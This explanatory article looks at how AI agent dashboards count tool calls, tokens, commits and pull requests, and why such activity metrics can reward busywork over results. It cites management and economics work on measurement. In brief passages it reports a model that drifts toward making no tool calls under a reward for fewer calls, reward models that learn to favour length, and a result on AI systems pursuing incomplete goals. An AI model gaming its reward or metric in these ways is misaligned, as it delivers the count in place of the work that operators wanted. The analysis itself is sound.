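# Activity metrics in AI agent dashboards and what they reward

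## What an agent dashboard shows and who acts on it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the model repeatedly decides what to do next until the task is complete, the program reaches a resource limit or the surrounding platform stops it. Companies that run agents can't know in advance how many passes through the loop a task will need or what they will cost, so they watch the agents on dashboards, which are pages of charts and totals that monitoring software updates as the agents work.

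Almost every such page uses the terms "tool call" and "token". A tool call is one request by an agent to run something outside the model, such as a search, a file edit or a database update. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe tool calls in *A Survey on AgentOps* as the way an agent interacts with its environment and gets feedback for its next decision. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, usually a word or part of one, and model providers bill by the token. Tool calls also increase token use. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-PO* that the result of a call stays in the text that the model processes again at every later step, so an early call adds to the bill for the rest of the run.

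### From one request to a chart

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses a customer's request for a refund on a defective product to show what monitoring software records. A planning agent splits the request into a policy check, a call to the refund system and a final verification. A policy agent finds that the customer is eligible for a refund of 1,299. A third agent then calls the refund system, but the call fails because the system requires a field for a refund reason code and the policy agent supplied one named "reason". The error occurs about two thirds of a second after the first log entry. To repair the run, the operators' software returns to the last healthy point and replays the affected steps.

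Monitoring software stores each of these steps as a span, a timed record of one piece of work. *Traces*, part of the documentation for the widely used open monitoring standard OpenTelemetry, lists what a span contains: a name, a start and end time, a status, further details and the identifier of its parent span. The root span has no parent and covers the whole operation. All the spans that share a trace identifier make up the trace, which is the record of the run. In the refund case, the customer's request would be the root span, with the policy check and the refund call beneath it. Real traces are usually longer. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) puts a typical run at tens to a few hundred spans and gives an example with 64.

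That 64-span run came from an agent named SQLAssistant.

OpenTelemetry also publishes naming rules for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* set standard names for invoking an agent and executing a tool, and standard fields for input and output tokens. The rules still have "Development" status, so names may change. According to *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), each agent invocation, model call and tool call becomes a span under these rules, while token use and duration become metrics.

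Many of those metrics are counters. A counter is a number that goes up by a fixed rule whenever a given event occurs, and OpenTelemetry's *Metrics* compares it to a car's odometer. The refund run adds one to the count of runs and one to the count of tool errors. The replayed steps add more tool calls, so the run that broke raises the tool-call total by more than a run that worked the first time. The software then charts the total for each hour or day, without showing what happened to the refund.

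Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, shows the same path. According to its maker, Anthropic, each user prompt starts a root span, and the model requests and tool calls that follow become its children. Separate counters track sessions, tokens, cost, lines of code, commits, pull requests and active time. Tracing is off by default and must be enabled separately, so a company can have the counts without any traces. Sentry's *AI Agents Dashboards* offer both. Charts show agent runs, model calls, tool calls, tokens and duration, and a table below them lets a viewer click on any run and read its steps.

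### Activity, output and outcome

A trace can look normal even when the agent's work is wrong, because a span's default status means only that the operation finished without an error. Wang and colleagues give the example of an expense agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. The spans for reading the receipt, classifying the expense, checking the policy and submitting the payment all complete successfully.

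Public administrators faced a similar difficulty long before there were agents. In a 2011 glossary, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, divided performance measures into those of activities, of outputs and of outcomes. Its successor, GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021), describes outputs as the products or services that a programme delivers and outcomes as its desired results. The classes carry over to agents with little change:

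- An activity metric measures what the agent did or consumed.
- An output metric measures what the agent produced.
- An outcome metric measures whether the result wanted came about.

The table sorts ten common dashboard numbers into these classes. In it, a commit is a saved set of changes to a codebase, and a pull request is a proposed change that a reviewer merges or rejects.

| Number | Class | What to bear in mind |
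|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | Activity | Cost charts usually multiply this number by a price |
| Model calls | Activity | Rises with every pass through the loop |
| Tool calls | Activity | A repeated search counts the same as a new one |
| Runs or sessions | Activity | Records a start, whatever follows |
| Active time | Activity | A slow agent scores higher than a fast one on the same task |
| Runs without errors | Activity | Describes how the steps ran; the answer may still be wrong |
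| Lines of code changed | Output | A long solution scores higher than a short one |
| Commits | Output | The same change can go in as one commit or as ten |
| Merged pull requests | Output | A reviewer accepted the change, which may still fail later |
| Closed tickets | Output | The customer may still have the problem |

Merged pull requests are a hard case because a merge, unlike a commit, shows that a person or an automated check found the change good enough to accept. But the goal is usually to fix a defect permanently. If the change fails and a developer reverts it a week later, the count does not go down, and the revert may be counted as another merged pull request.

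Closed tickets mislead more easily, since "closed" sounds like "solved". A customer may have given up, or may open a second ticket the next day about the same fault. If the agent closes both, the dashboard counts two closed tickets for a problem that is still unsolved. How well closed tickets measure solved problems depends on the rule for closing them, which differs between products.

None of the ten is an outcome metric. Outcomes tend to appear later, and often in another system, such as a list of reopened bugs. Dashboard labels can obscure the difference between activity and outcomes. *How to Monitor Claude Code with OpenTelemetry* (halyph, 2026) describes the commit counter as a "Productivity metric" and the line count as "Development velocity".

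### Busywork, exploration and checking

Busywork means actions that raise a count without improving the desired result. The definition doesn't require intent, because an agent can produce a lot of busywork without any.

Ye and colleagues examined 221 runs by two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on GAIA, a set of questions that take many steps and several tools to answer. They judged that 68% of all tool calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. They attribute this largely to training, because an extra search doesn't lower the reward if the reward depends only on a correct final answer. They judged the calls in hindsight, however, and some searches that found nothing may have been sensible when the agent made them.

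Poor memory is another cause of busywork. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent looking for a laptop in a simulated house. It has ruled out the dresser and still has the bed, the drawer and the shelf to try. If the agent's written summary of its progress omits that it ruled out the dresser, it may go back there, which is busywork. Looking in the drawer is exploration, even if the drawer turns out to be empty, because the agent did not yet know what was in it.

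Some of an agent's waste is in the reasoning it writes between actions. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model marked passages of an agent's earlier reasoning as wasteful, and researchers deleted them and let the agent choose its next action again. On one benchmark, the choice shifted significantly in 10.5% of turns, compared with 37.9% when they deleted all the earlier reasoning. Most of the marked text made no detectable difference to the next action, though some evidently did.

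Checking also adds steps, but skipping it can lead to failure. *SWE-Trail* (2026) describes a software bug that a coding agent failed to fix in five attempts. Each time, the agent made a one-line edit and never validated it. The researchers then collected five new runs, with extra effort spent at the point where the earlier runs had gone wrong, and four of them fixed the bug. The deciding evidence came from a test command that the agent itself proposed. This is a single case, but *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found a similar pattern across 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents. Agents that gathered context before editing and put more effort into validation succeeded more often.

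The number of steps cannot distinguish these kinds of work. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two runs on the same bug, by models that newer ones have since replaced. In the first, which took 37 actions, the agent read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and succeeded. In the second, which took 36, the agent produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. Exploration can also go on too long. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) finds that for every model there is usually a point beyond which opening more files signals struggle.

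A rough test for busywork is whether the result, or the grounds for trusting it, would be worse without the action. The test includes grounds for trust so that passing checks aren't dismissed as busywork. A passing check changes nothing in the code and can look like waste in a single run, but over many runs such checks catch errors. That doesn't justify checking a result a third time when nothing has changed, and Ye and colleagues count re-verifying a confirmed result among the removable calls.

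### Who acts on the numbers

The same chart can serve four kinds of reader, who do different things with it.

- The engineer who debugs uses a count as a signpost. A jump in tool errors leads to a trace, and the trace leads to the faulty step. In the refund case the error appears in the refund call, while its cause lies one step earlier, with the policy agent. The engineer gains nothing from a higher or lower total as such.
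- The manager who ranks staff or agents compares totals. Dynatrace's *Claude Code Agent monitoring*, a monitoring vendor's product page, offers its dashboard to "engineering and AI leaders" who want to follow spending, sessions, active time and tool activity. Anthropic lets administrators label the counters by team or department, and with those labels a chart of usage can become a ranking of teams.
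- The buyer who renews a contract has to decide whether an agent earned its price. If the evidence on the table is a quarter's total of runs or closed tickets, the busier product has an advantage.
- The developer who tunes or trains the agent can change its behaviour until the number moves. Ye and colleagues trained one model with a conventional reward for making fewer tool calls. Partway through training it drifted towards making none at all.

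The manager and the buyer select whichever agent, prompt or model version scores highest on a number, then keep, buy or deploy it. The developer optimises, changing an agent so that a number rises (or, in the case above, falls). Selection can favour busywork without changing any agent, because the busier one stays in use. Optimisation can create new busywork, or remove useful checks when the target is a low count. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, applies to both.

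An agent's activity can be a poor guide to its results. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) draws on 143,209 runs and finds that agents with nearly equal results can work in consistently different ways. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, the coding agent SWE-agent averaged 33 steps and another, Agentless, averaged 13. On the 54 tasks that both solved, the averages were 20.4 and 13.0. A manager who treated steps as a sign of effort would rank SWE-agent first on those 54 tasks, although both agents solved them all. People who choose or improve agents by the activity counts on a dashboard may therefore favour visible busywork.

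## Find out what each number counts

Two dashboards can each have a chart called "pull requests" and count different events. Vendors usually define what they count in their documentation, often on a page called a metrics reference or a glossary. Anyone who ranks, buys or tunes agents based on a number should read that page first. Vendors also change their definitions, so an old chart may need rechecking.

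### Pull requests created and pull requests merged

A company can send Claude Code's telemetry, a stream of measurements, to monitoring software of its choice. According to Anthropic, one counter goes up when Claude Code creates a pull request with a shell command or through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools). The pull request still counts if a reviewer rejects it or nobody merges it.

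Anthropic also hosts an analytics page for its customers, which counts differently. Its "PRs with CC" figure is the number of merged pull requests that contain at least one line written with Claude Code. A 500-line pull request counts once, whether Claude Code wrote every line or only one.

The pull request total in the telemetry can be higher or lower than the one on the analytics page. A pull request that Claude Code opened and a reviewer rejected appears only in the telemetry. If a developer opens a pull request by hand with a single line from Claude Code in it, and a reviewer merges it, it appears only on the analytics page.

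Anthropic's software identifies the lines Claude Code wrote by comparing the added lines in each merged pull request with Claude Code's output from sessions that edited the same files. It checks sessions from 21 days before the merge to two days after. It ignores differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters, and skips lock files, build output, test data and other generated material. Code that developers have rewritten by more than 20% does not count as Claude Code's.

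Anthropic describes the results as a deliberate underestimate, but the size of the underestimate depends on the team. If a pull request waits a month for review and nobody uses Claude Code on it during that time, the sessions that contributed to it fall outside the window and the pull request isn't counted. A team with slow reviewers can therefore seem to use Claude Code less than a team with fast ones.

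In GitHub's metrics for Copilot, its coding assistant, one field counts the pull requests that Copilot's cloud agent created on a given day, and another counts the agent's pull requests merged that day. GitHub added the merged count and a time-to-merge figure in February 2026, as announced in *Pull request throughput and time to merge available in Copilot usage metrics* (2026).

A pull request counts as created on the day it is opened and as merged on the day it is merged, so the two figures for one day may describe different pull requests. If the agent opens 20 on Friday and reviewers merge 15 of them on Monday, Friday shows 20 created and 0 merged, while Monday shows 0 created and 15 merged. Neither day's figures give a merge rate. A pull request counts as reviewed on each day it receives a review, so adding up five daily figures can count the same one five times.

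An average can rise without any increase in output. The "PRs per user" chart on Anthropic's analytics page divides the day's merged pull requests by the day's active users. With 30 merges and 15 active users, the result is 2. If five of those people stop using Claude Code and the team still merges 30, it rises to 3. Anthropic's help page *Claude Code usage analytics*, however, lists what seems to be the same figure as pull requests *opened* per user. An administrator can check which one the chart counts by opening several pull requests, leaving them unmerged and looking at the chart after the next daily update.

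### Lines accepted, changed and merged

Line counts vary even more, because code can disappear at several points between an agent's first draft and the finished product. "Lines of code accepted" on Anthropic's analytics page counts the lines that Claude Code wrote and users accepted in their sessions. It does not track later deletions, so a developer who accepts 200 lines and deletes them an hour later still has 200 accepted lines. The help page therefore overstates what the number measures when it describes it as the code that a team "incorporates into their work".

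An edit can count as accepted without a person approving it. Claude Code's telemetry counts accepted and rejected edits and records the source of each decision, which can be a user, a configuration setting, or a hook (a script that runs automatically at a set point). A team that lets Claude Code edit files without asking will have an acceptance rate close to 100%, whatever its developers think of the code.

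Anthropic counts only what it calls effective lines in merged pull requests, meaning lines with more than three characters after the software tidies the spacing. Blank lines and lone brackets therefore don't count. This removes one easy way to inflate the total, though longer solutions still produce higher totals.

GitHub's "Lines of code changed with AI" is the total number of lines that Copilot's users and agents add and delete in the editor over 28 days. Replacing one line therefore counts as two, and writing a hundred lines and then deleting them counts as two hundred. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* calls line counts a "directional view" of output, which is fair because the total includes code that nobody committed.

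Fields in the same report don't always count the same activity. GitHub's reports include edits that agents make directly in the count of lines added, but not in the count of lines suggested. Dividing lines added by lines suggested to get an acceptance rate could therefore give a figure well above 100%.

Anthropic's analytics page also has a leaderboard that ranks the top 10 users only by volume, measured in pull requests or lines. Administrators can export the figures for all users. Anthropic suggests using the leaderboard to find people who can share techniques and help new users.

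### Tool calls and errors

General monitoring products cover many kinds of agents, so they depend on what each agent reports. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's conventions required a record of an agent's invocation to include the operation and the model provider, but only recommended including token counts. Software can follow the conventions without reporting tokens, so a gap on the chart may mean missing data.

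Under the conventions, existing software built on version 1.36 or earlier should also keep its current field names by default. Two agents in the same company may therefore report the same activity under different names, and a chart that uses only one name will leave out activity reported under the other.

Products count tool calls differently. The *Metrics Reference Glossary* from Cloudera, a data-software company, defines the tool call count for agent workflows as all calls to tools or sub-agents. If an agent hands work to three sub-agents and each runs one search, the count is six, whereas counting only searches would give three. Claude Code logs a tool result only after the tool has run and records a refused call as a separate decision event, so a chart of tool results omits calls that a user or a setting blocked.

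Error rates have a similar problem. Cloudera calculates the error rate as the percentage of spans that returned an error, so a run with two errors in ten spans has a rate of 20%. If the agent adds ten needless searches that all work, the rate falls to 10%, although the run still has two errors.

According to Grafana Labs' documentation page *Monitor agents with analytics*, its dashboard counts attempts to load a skill, read its files or run its commands. A skill is a packaged set of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. The count does not show whether the skill loaded successfully or influenced anything the model did later. Exit codes, the numbers with which programs signal success or failure, do not determine what the dashboard counts as an error, so a command that ends with a failure code can still appear as an execution without an error.

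The skill counts are also estimates. Grafana Labs warns that the method can miss activity, extrapolate from sparse readings or report a lifetime total instead of the total for the selected period. An agent may have used a skill even if the result is empty.

A jump or drop on a chart can come from a change in how the number is calculated. Some of Grafana's cost charts switch partway from estimates based on tokens to costs recorded for each request, so a sudden change at that point doesn't necessarily mean that spending changed. Before version 2.1.222, Claude Code attached the name of an MCP server to every model request that followed a call to that server. Later versions attach the name only to requests that use the server's result, and Anthropic tells administrators to expect a drop in charts based on these names after the upgrade.

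### Completed, finished and successful

Some labels sound like outcome metrics. Cloudera's "Task Completion" records success or failure based only on the execution status code of the final task, which shows whether that task ran. The expense agent that reimbursed a sightseeing tour would count as a success because its final task ran.

Cloudera also lists metrics that use a language model to grade, for example, whether an answer is faithful to the material supplied and whether the agent chose the right tool. These grades come closer to measuring the quality of the work, but "Task Completion" doesn't include them.

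*Agent platform sessions*, from GitLab, a code hosting and review service like GitHub, defines "completion rate" as the proportion of agent sessions that finished, with no stated requirement that the result be good. The duration figures cover only finished sessions. If an agent handles easy requests in two minutes but gets stuck on hard ones and never finishes them, its average duration can look excellent.

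In the OpenTelemetry conventions, the closest measures of whether an agent's run succeeded are an error type, recorded if the operation failed, and the reason the model stopped writing, typically that it reached a natural stop or ran out of permitted length. Neither shows that the answer was right. Sentry's dashboards include tool errors and estimated model costs alongside activity counts, but no chart of results. Grafana Labs shows evaluation scores and pass rates on a quality tab, separate from the tabs for usage and performance, so a manager who opens only the usage tab won't see them.

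### Users, sessions and events

The name of a user count doesn't show what someone must do to be counted. GitLab calls someone a "power user" of Duo, its AI assistant, if they have used at least three of its features in the last 30 days. A developer who tries three features once each therefore qualifies, while one who uses a single feature all day does not.

GitHub sorts Copilot users into phases. A user is engaged with a feature if they use it on at least two different days within 28. Users engaged with one of three agent features are in the "Agent first" phase, and those engaged with two or more are in "Multi-agent". One of the three is Copilot's code review, and an automatic review of a developer's pull request counts as use even if the developer ignores it. An administrator who turns on automatic reviews can therefore move developers into "Agent first" even if they don't change how they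 work.

GitHub's definition of "passive users" includes people who ask Copilot questions every day but never let it complete or edit their code. The impact dashboard compares engaged and passive users on pull requests merged per person. A difference may reflect the tool, but it may also arise because developers who already write a lot of code adopt new tools sooner.

GitLab's newer dashboard, announced on October 20, 2026, collects sessions and events from Duo and from connected outside agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex (Lee, 2026, *A Dashboard Shows You the Agent. It Doesn’t Prove the Change*). According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, each row shows a session's agent type, project, start time and number of audit events, and a viewer can open the session to read the events in order. The table has no column for the session's result.

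The feature is still in beta, and event storage is off by default. GitLab also attributes a session's events by default to a service account, an identity that belongs to software, and puts the name of the person who started the session in a separate field. A ranking by event author would therefore put many people's work under one name.

The number of events can also rise because GitLab records more. KIberblick's *GitLab 19.6* (2026) reports that since version 19.6, released on November 19, 2026, every action an agent takes through GitLab's MCP server creates an audit event. A company that upgraded that week may see more events in December than in October, even if its agents did the same work.

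### One fix, two agents

Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but its software applies it only to orders above 100. The fix changes one line of code, which version control records as one line removed and one line added. Two agents deliver exactly this fix.

Agent A reads three files, runs the tests, edits the line, runs the tests again, commits the change and opens a pull request. That makes 8 tool calls. A reviewer merges the pull request.

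Agent B first writes a new discount module of 120 lines, commits it and opens a pull request. It then closes that pull request, deletes the module and commits the deletion. Finally, it edits the one faulty line, commits the edit and opens a new pull request, which a reviewer merges. It also reads files 10 times and runs the tests 6 times. Together with 3 edits, 3 commits, 2 pull requests opened and 1 closed, that makes 25 tool calls. In total, it adds 121 lines and removes 121.

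Agent B's merged pull request contains the same single line as Agent A's. It compares the finished branch with the shop's existing code, so it doesn't show the module that Agent B added and then removed.

The table applies the vendors' rules as though their software could watch both agents. It assumes that users accepted every edit.

| Counter | Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Every tool that the agent ran | 8 | 25 |
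| Edits accepted | Anthropic, telemetry: each edit that a user or a setting allowed | 1 | 3 |
| Lines added | Anthropic, telemetry: code added in the session | 1 | 121 |
| Lines removed | Anthropic, telemetry: code removed in the session | 1 | 121 |
| Lines changed with AI | GitHub: lines added plus lines deleted in the editor | 2 | 242 |
| Lines accepted | Anthropic, analytics: later deletions ignored | 1 | 121 |
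| Commits | Anthropic, telemetry: each commit when the agent makes it | 1 | 3 |
| Pull requests created | Anthropic, telemetry: each one when the agent opens it | 1 | 2 |
| Pull requests merged | Anthropic, analytics: merged, with at least one assisted line | 1 | 1 |
| Effective lines merged | Anthropic, analytics: assisted lines of more than three characters | 1 | 1 |

Agent B has the higher number in eight of the ten rows, although both agents produced the same result. Its count is about three times Agent A's for tool calls and 121 times for lines changed. Only the two counts taken from the merged change are equal, and even these depend on what the dashboard takes from the merge. If the reviewer kept the separate commits, the number of commits in the shop's main code would again be one for Agent A and three for Agent B.

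Each agent also ran one session, which finished without an error in its last step, so GitLab's completion rate and Cloudera's "Task Completion" would be equal for both agents too. They would still be equal even if both agents had changed the wrong line.

The merged counts don't measure the tokens or time spent on the work. Agent B probably used more tokens, and a reviewer may have spent time on the pull request it closed. Some of its six test runs may have been useful checks, but only the trace would show whether they were.

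### Five questions for any number

The same five questions apply to a plain counter, a composite such as Salesforce's work units, and a support vendor's count of resolved conversations.

1. What event raises it? In GitHub's metrics, pressing the Copy button on a block of Copilot's code counts as accepting it, while copying the same code with Ctrl+C does not. An identical field name is no guarantee of an identical event. GitHub uses one name both for the prompts that people send to Copilot and for the jobs that they start with other companies' agents.

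2. At what moment does it go up? GitHub's median time to merge covers only the pull requests that somebody merged that day. If an agent's difficult changes sit unreviewed for weeks, they don't affect the median until someone merges them. Those that nobody merges never affect it.

3. Can it fall? A plain counter normally can't, so discarded work stays in the total. Some dashboards start again from zero at fixed times. Anthropic resets Claude Code's usage figures at the start of each calendar month, so a low number of accepted lines on the third of the month says little about the team.

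4. Who can trigger it? Claude Code's session counter goes up when a user merely opens the screen for managing agents, although Anthropic labels those sessions so that an administrator can filter them out. The log of user prompts also includes turns that Claude Code started on its own. A merge normally needs a reviewer's agreement, but an agent can add to its own count of tool calls or commits without anyone's.

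5. What does it leave out? GitHub's main usage charts exclude Copilot's command-line tool, so developers who work in a terminal can look idle. Anthropic's merged counts cover only code hosted on github.com, and a company that runs its own GitHub server gets usage figures alone. Coverage is incomplete even where a product is supposed to count everything. Lee notes GitHub's warning that measurements sent from users' machines can undercount activity, and its advice to use them for trends and not for exact accounting.

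## Work out what a number rewards

The two agents that fixed the discount rule delivered the same line of code, one with 8 tool calls and the other with 25. This difference matters only when a company uses a chart of tool calls to decide something, and how much it matters depends on the decision. From weakest to strongest pressure, a company can display a number, rank people by it, select agents by it or train agents on it.

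### Display, ranking, selection and training

Displaying a number on a dashboard can change the habits of the people who run the agents, even if no reward depends on it. It has no direct effect on the agents, which normally don't see the dashboard.

GitHub accidentally tested this in May 2016, when it removed two counters from developers' profiles without warning. One showed the current streak of consecutive days with a contribution, and the other showed the longest streak ever. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) studied 433,138 developers who were active around that time. After the change, long streaks became less common and weekend activity fell compared with weekdays. Days with exactly one contribution also became rarer, which suggests that some developers had been adding one small contribution a day to keep their streaks going. The effect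 varied, and developers in China kept up their streaks at about the same level as before. The study didn't measure the quality of the lost contributions and only speculates that they were not very productive. Still, a chart of agent runs per day could easily lead someone to start a pointless run on a Saturday to avoid a gap.

Ranking people by a number gives them a stronger reason to raise it. If a manager ranks developers by tool calls, a developer can raise their count by asking an agent to review finished work a second time or to research a question they have already answered. The agent hasn't changed, but it gets more requests that nobody needs. The token leaderboards of 2026 put this kind of pressure on staff.

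Selecting agents by an activity metric can favor busy agents even if nobody changes their behavior in response to the number. A company that tries 20 versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the most closed tickets may be keeping the busiest version rather than the best one.

Training is the strongest pressure because it can produce behaviour that no earlier version of the agent had. For example, the model that Ye and colleagues rewarded for making fewer tool calls drifted towards making none. A similar problem can arise with reward models, which developers train to score answers and then use to train other models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which good answers tend to be long because they are informative. A reward model could learn to score answers by their length, and optimising for its score would then produce longer answers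 that are no better.

A company can attach stronger incentives to a metric without changing the chart. An engineer may add a tool-call total to a dashboard in spring, and the company may use it in a performance review by summer and in a training reward by autumn.

### Measures that cover part of the job

Management writers described the problem decades before there were AI agents. Martin's *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements* summarises V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article of the same name. In one of Ridgway's cases, a public employment office judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they interviewed quickly and placed very few applicants in jobs. In another, a law enforcement agency set its investigators a quota of eight cases a month, and towards the end of each month they picked quick, easy cases and left urgent but difficult ones waiting. Factory managers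 who wanted to set monthly production records neglected repairs and maintenance.

All these measures motivated people. The interviewers worked hard at the part of the job that somebody counted, and a coding agent trained to make more commits could do the same.

Ridgway saw a difficulty with adding more measures as a remedy. A person with several targets has to judge whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another, and the targets provide no way to decide. A composite score settles this by weighting each measure, but it is only as good as its weights. If a merged pull request earns an agent ten points and a test run earns one, the score counts ten test runs as equal to one merged pull request. People may also react badly to a composite. Ridgway reported that one used by the US Air Force lowered morale, set crews against each other and distorted communication.

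*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another. One insurance company wanted its staff to pay medical claims accurately, and tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers usually objected only when they were paid too little. The company also tracked how many claims its staff paid within two days, which discouraged them from writing to doctors about unclear claims. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

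Kerr blamed such schemes partly on a fascination with simple, countable standards. A company that judges its refund agents by speed and complaints would repeat the insurer's mistake, because an agent that approves every doubtful refund does well on both.

### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic treatment of when it is better not to reward a measure at all. The "agent" in the title is a hired worker and the "principal" is the employer. The paper's leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

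In the simplest version, an employee divides effort between a task that the employer can measure, t₁, and one that the employer can't, t₂. The effort costs the employee C and brings the employer a benefit P, both of which depend on t₁ and t₂. The employer sees only a signal x, which is the effort on the first task plus a random error e, and pays a wage w based on it:

x = t₁ + e

w = αx + β

Here β is a fixed salary and α is the extra pay for each unit of measured performance. The employee adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost more than it earns. They stop when the cost of an extra unit reaches α on the measured task and zero on the unmeasured task, which earns nothing. They can still put some effort into the unmeasured task, since people often like their work up to a point.

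Knowing this, the employer looks for the α that gives the two of them the most together, after deducting the cost of effort and of the risk that the employee bears from errors in measurement. The answer is:

α = (P₁ − P₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

P₁ and P₂ are the employer's gains from a little more work on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each task gets harder as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ shows how much harder one task gets when the employee does more of the other. r is the employee's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

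As the top line of the formula shows, the reward for the measured task should start from the task's value, P₁, and fall by the value of the other work it displaces. If measurement is perfect, each task is worth 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best α is 0.5, half of what it would be if the tasks didn't compete. If the unmeasured task is worth 3 instead, the best α is −0.5, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful.

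The result is stronger if both tasks draw on a single pool of attention, so that an hour on either is equally hard for the employee. Any positive α then moves all the attention to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy, care or advice. If the job is worthless without those, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, because a bonus would make the contractor attend only to the deadline. A contractor on a fixed fee is still willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how to divide it, so the homeowner can ask for courtesy, care and advice as well as punctuality.

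### Which assumptions carry over to agents

Two parts of the model hardly apply to an AI agent. An agent has no income to protect, so it needs no compensation for risk, and it doesn't tire as a person does, though the operator pays for its extra steps. Neither difference makes the activity count a sound measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that risk aversion isn't essential to their analysis, and that a worker's ability to manipulate the measure can lead to the same results.

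An AI agent also has a single pool of attention to divide whenever its limit on steps, tokens or time is tight. Suppose an agent may take 40 steps, each of which is either an edit or a check, and an edit is useful only if its own check follows it. The best split is 20 edits and 20 checks, which gives 20 useful edits. Rewarding every edit favours 40 edits and no checks, which doubles the number of edits but makes none of them useful.

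*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a more general result of this kind by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They formalised the idea that leaving some of what people care about out of an AI system's stated goal can be catastrophic when the system makes the best possible use of its resources for that goal. If an agent uses all its resources on the part of a job that is counted, it has none left for the rest.

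If the limit is generous, the work can be sound, but the company pays for unnecessary steps. An agent with 400 steps can make its 20 edits, check each one and still add a hundred pointless searches.

The model also assumes that the worker knows about the reward and responds to it. An employee can change their habits after reading a bonus scheme, but an agent changes only if someone trains it on the number or puts the number in its instructions. Displaying the number or ranking agents by it therefore affects them mainly through the people who train or instruct them.

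An agent usually follows its instructions even when it isn't rewarded for doing so, much as a contractor on a fixed fee does. So if it matters that the agent checks its edits, but nobody can measure that well, a developer can leave the edit count out of the reward and tell the agent to check them.

Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies also apply to agents. The first is to give tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that aren't to different workers. A company could have one agent write code and another review it, each with its own budget, so that rewarding writing no longer takes steps away from review. The second is to use rules where measurement is poor. For example, a rule that blocks identical searches within the same run removes one source of busywork without any scoring.

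### Information and motivation

In *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996), Robert Austin divides measurement by its intended use. Motivational measurement is meant to change what people do, as a sales bonus does. Informational measurement is meant to help someone understand or run a process, as a car's low-oil light does, and it is most accurate when people behave as though nobody were measuring them.

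Whether a number is informational or motivational depends on how people use it. If a project is three weeks late, a manager can use that fact to send help or to decide who gets a raise. The tool-error count in the refund case was informational for the engineer who used it to find the faulty call. It would become motivational if a manager used it to decide which team should lose its agent.

Austin argues that unless trust is unusually high, workers won't believe a promise that management will use a number only for information. He quotes Ridgway, who says people probably treat even purely informational measures as "definitions of the important aspects" of their job. Austin also criticises the popular comparison between a manager's measures and cockpit instruments. He suggests it would be accurate only if the plane had gremlins who worked the flaps and fuel supply, controlled the readings, and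 feared that the pilot would replace them.

An agent that nobody has trained or instructed on a number has no reason to distort it, so its tool-call log is probably better information than an employee's timesheet. But the people who write its prompts and decide when to run it are in the same position as the workers Austin describes. He also warns that the designers of a measure usually can't control how others use it later.

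He sees two ways to avoid the problem. One is to use a measure so complete that nobody can raise it without doing the job well, but such measures are rare. The other is to rule out certain uses of the number, for example through a culture in which judging people by it is unthinkable. An agent dashboard could have a written rule that keeps debugging counts out of staff reviews, purchasing decisions and training rewards.

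Behn's *Why Measure Performance?* lists eight purposes for which public managers measure performance, which are to evaluate, control, budget, motivate, promote, celebrate, learn and improve. He concludes that no single measure is suitable for all eight. Token use, for example, is a good basis for a budget but a poor one for a promotion.

In *Vanity Metrics vs. Actionable Metrics*, the entrepreneur Eric Ries asks whether a number helps anyone make a decision. A company that learns its website had 10,000 hits doesn't know what caused them or what to do next, so Ries calls hits a vanity metric. His example of an actionable metric is revenue per customer in an experiment where only half the customers see a new feature. If it is 20% higher for those customers, the company knows it should release the feature to everyone. Ries adds that analytics software shows mostly vanity metrics by default,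 because they are the easiest to measure and make people feel good.

The Next Big Idea Club's *Why Vanity Metrics are Dangerous*, a reprint of another post by Ries, describes how teams credit whatever they were working on at the time when a vanity metric rises, and blame someone else when it falls. Over time, the teams develop incompatible beliefs about what works. The same could happen with a count of agent runs. If the count rose because someone set a scheduled job to run twice, one team might credit its new prompt and another its training course.

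The result of Ries's test depends on the decision being made, just as Austin's division depends on how the number is used. A total of 10,000 tool calls is a vanity metric for judging whether the agents are any good, but it is actionable for deciding whether to raise the limit on a paid search service.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

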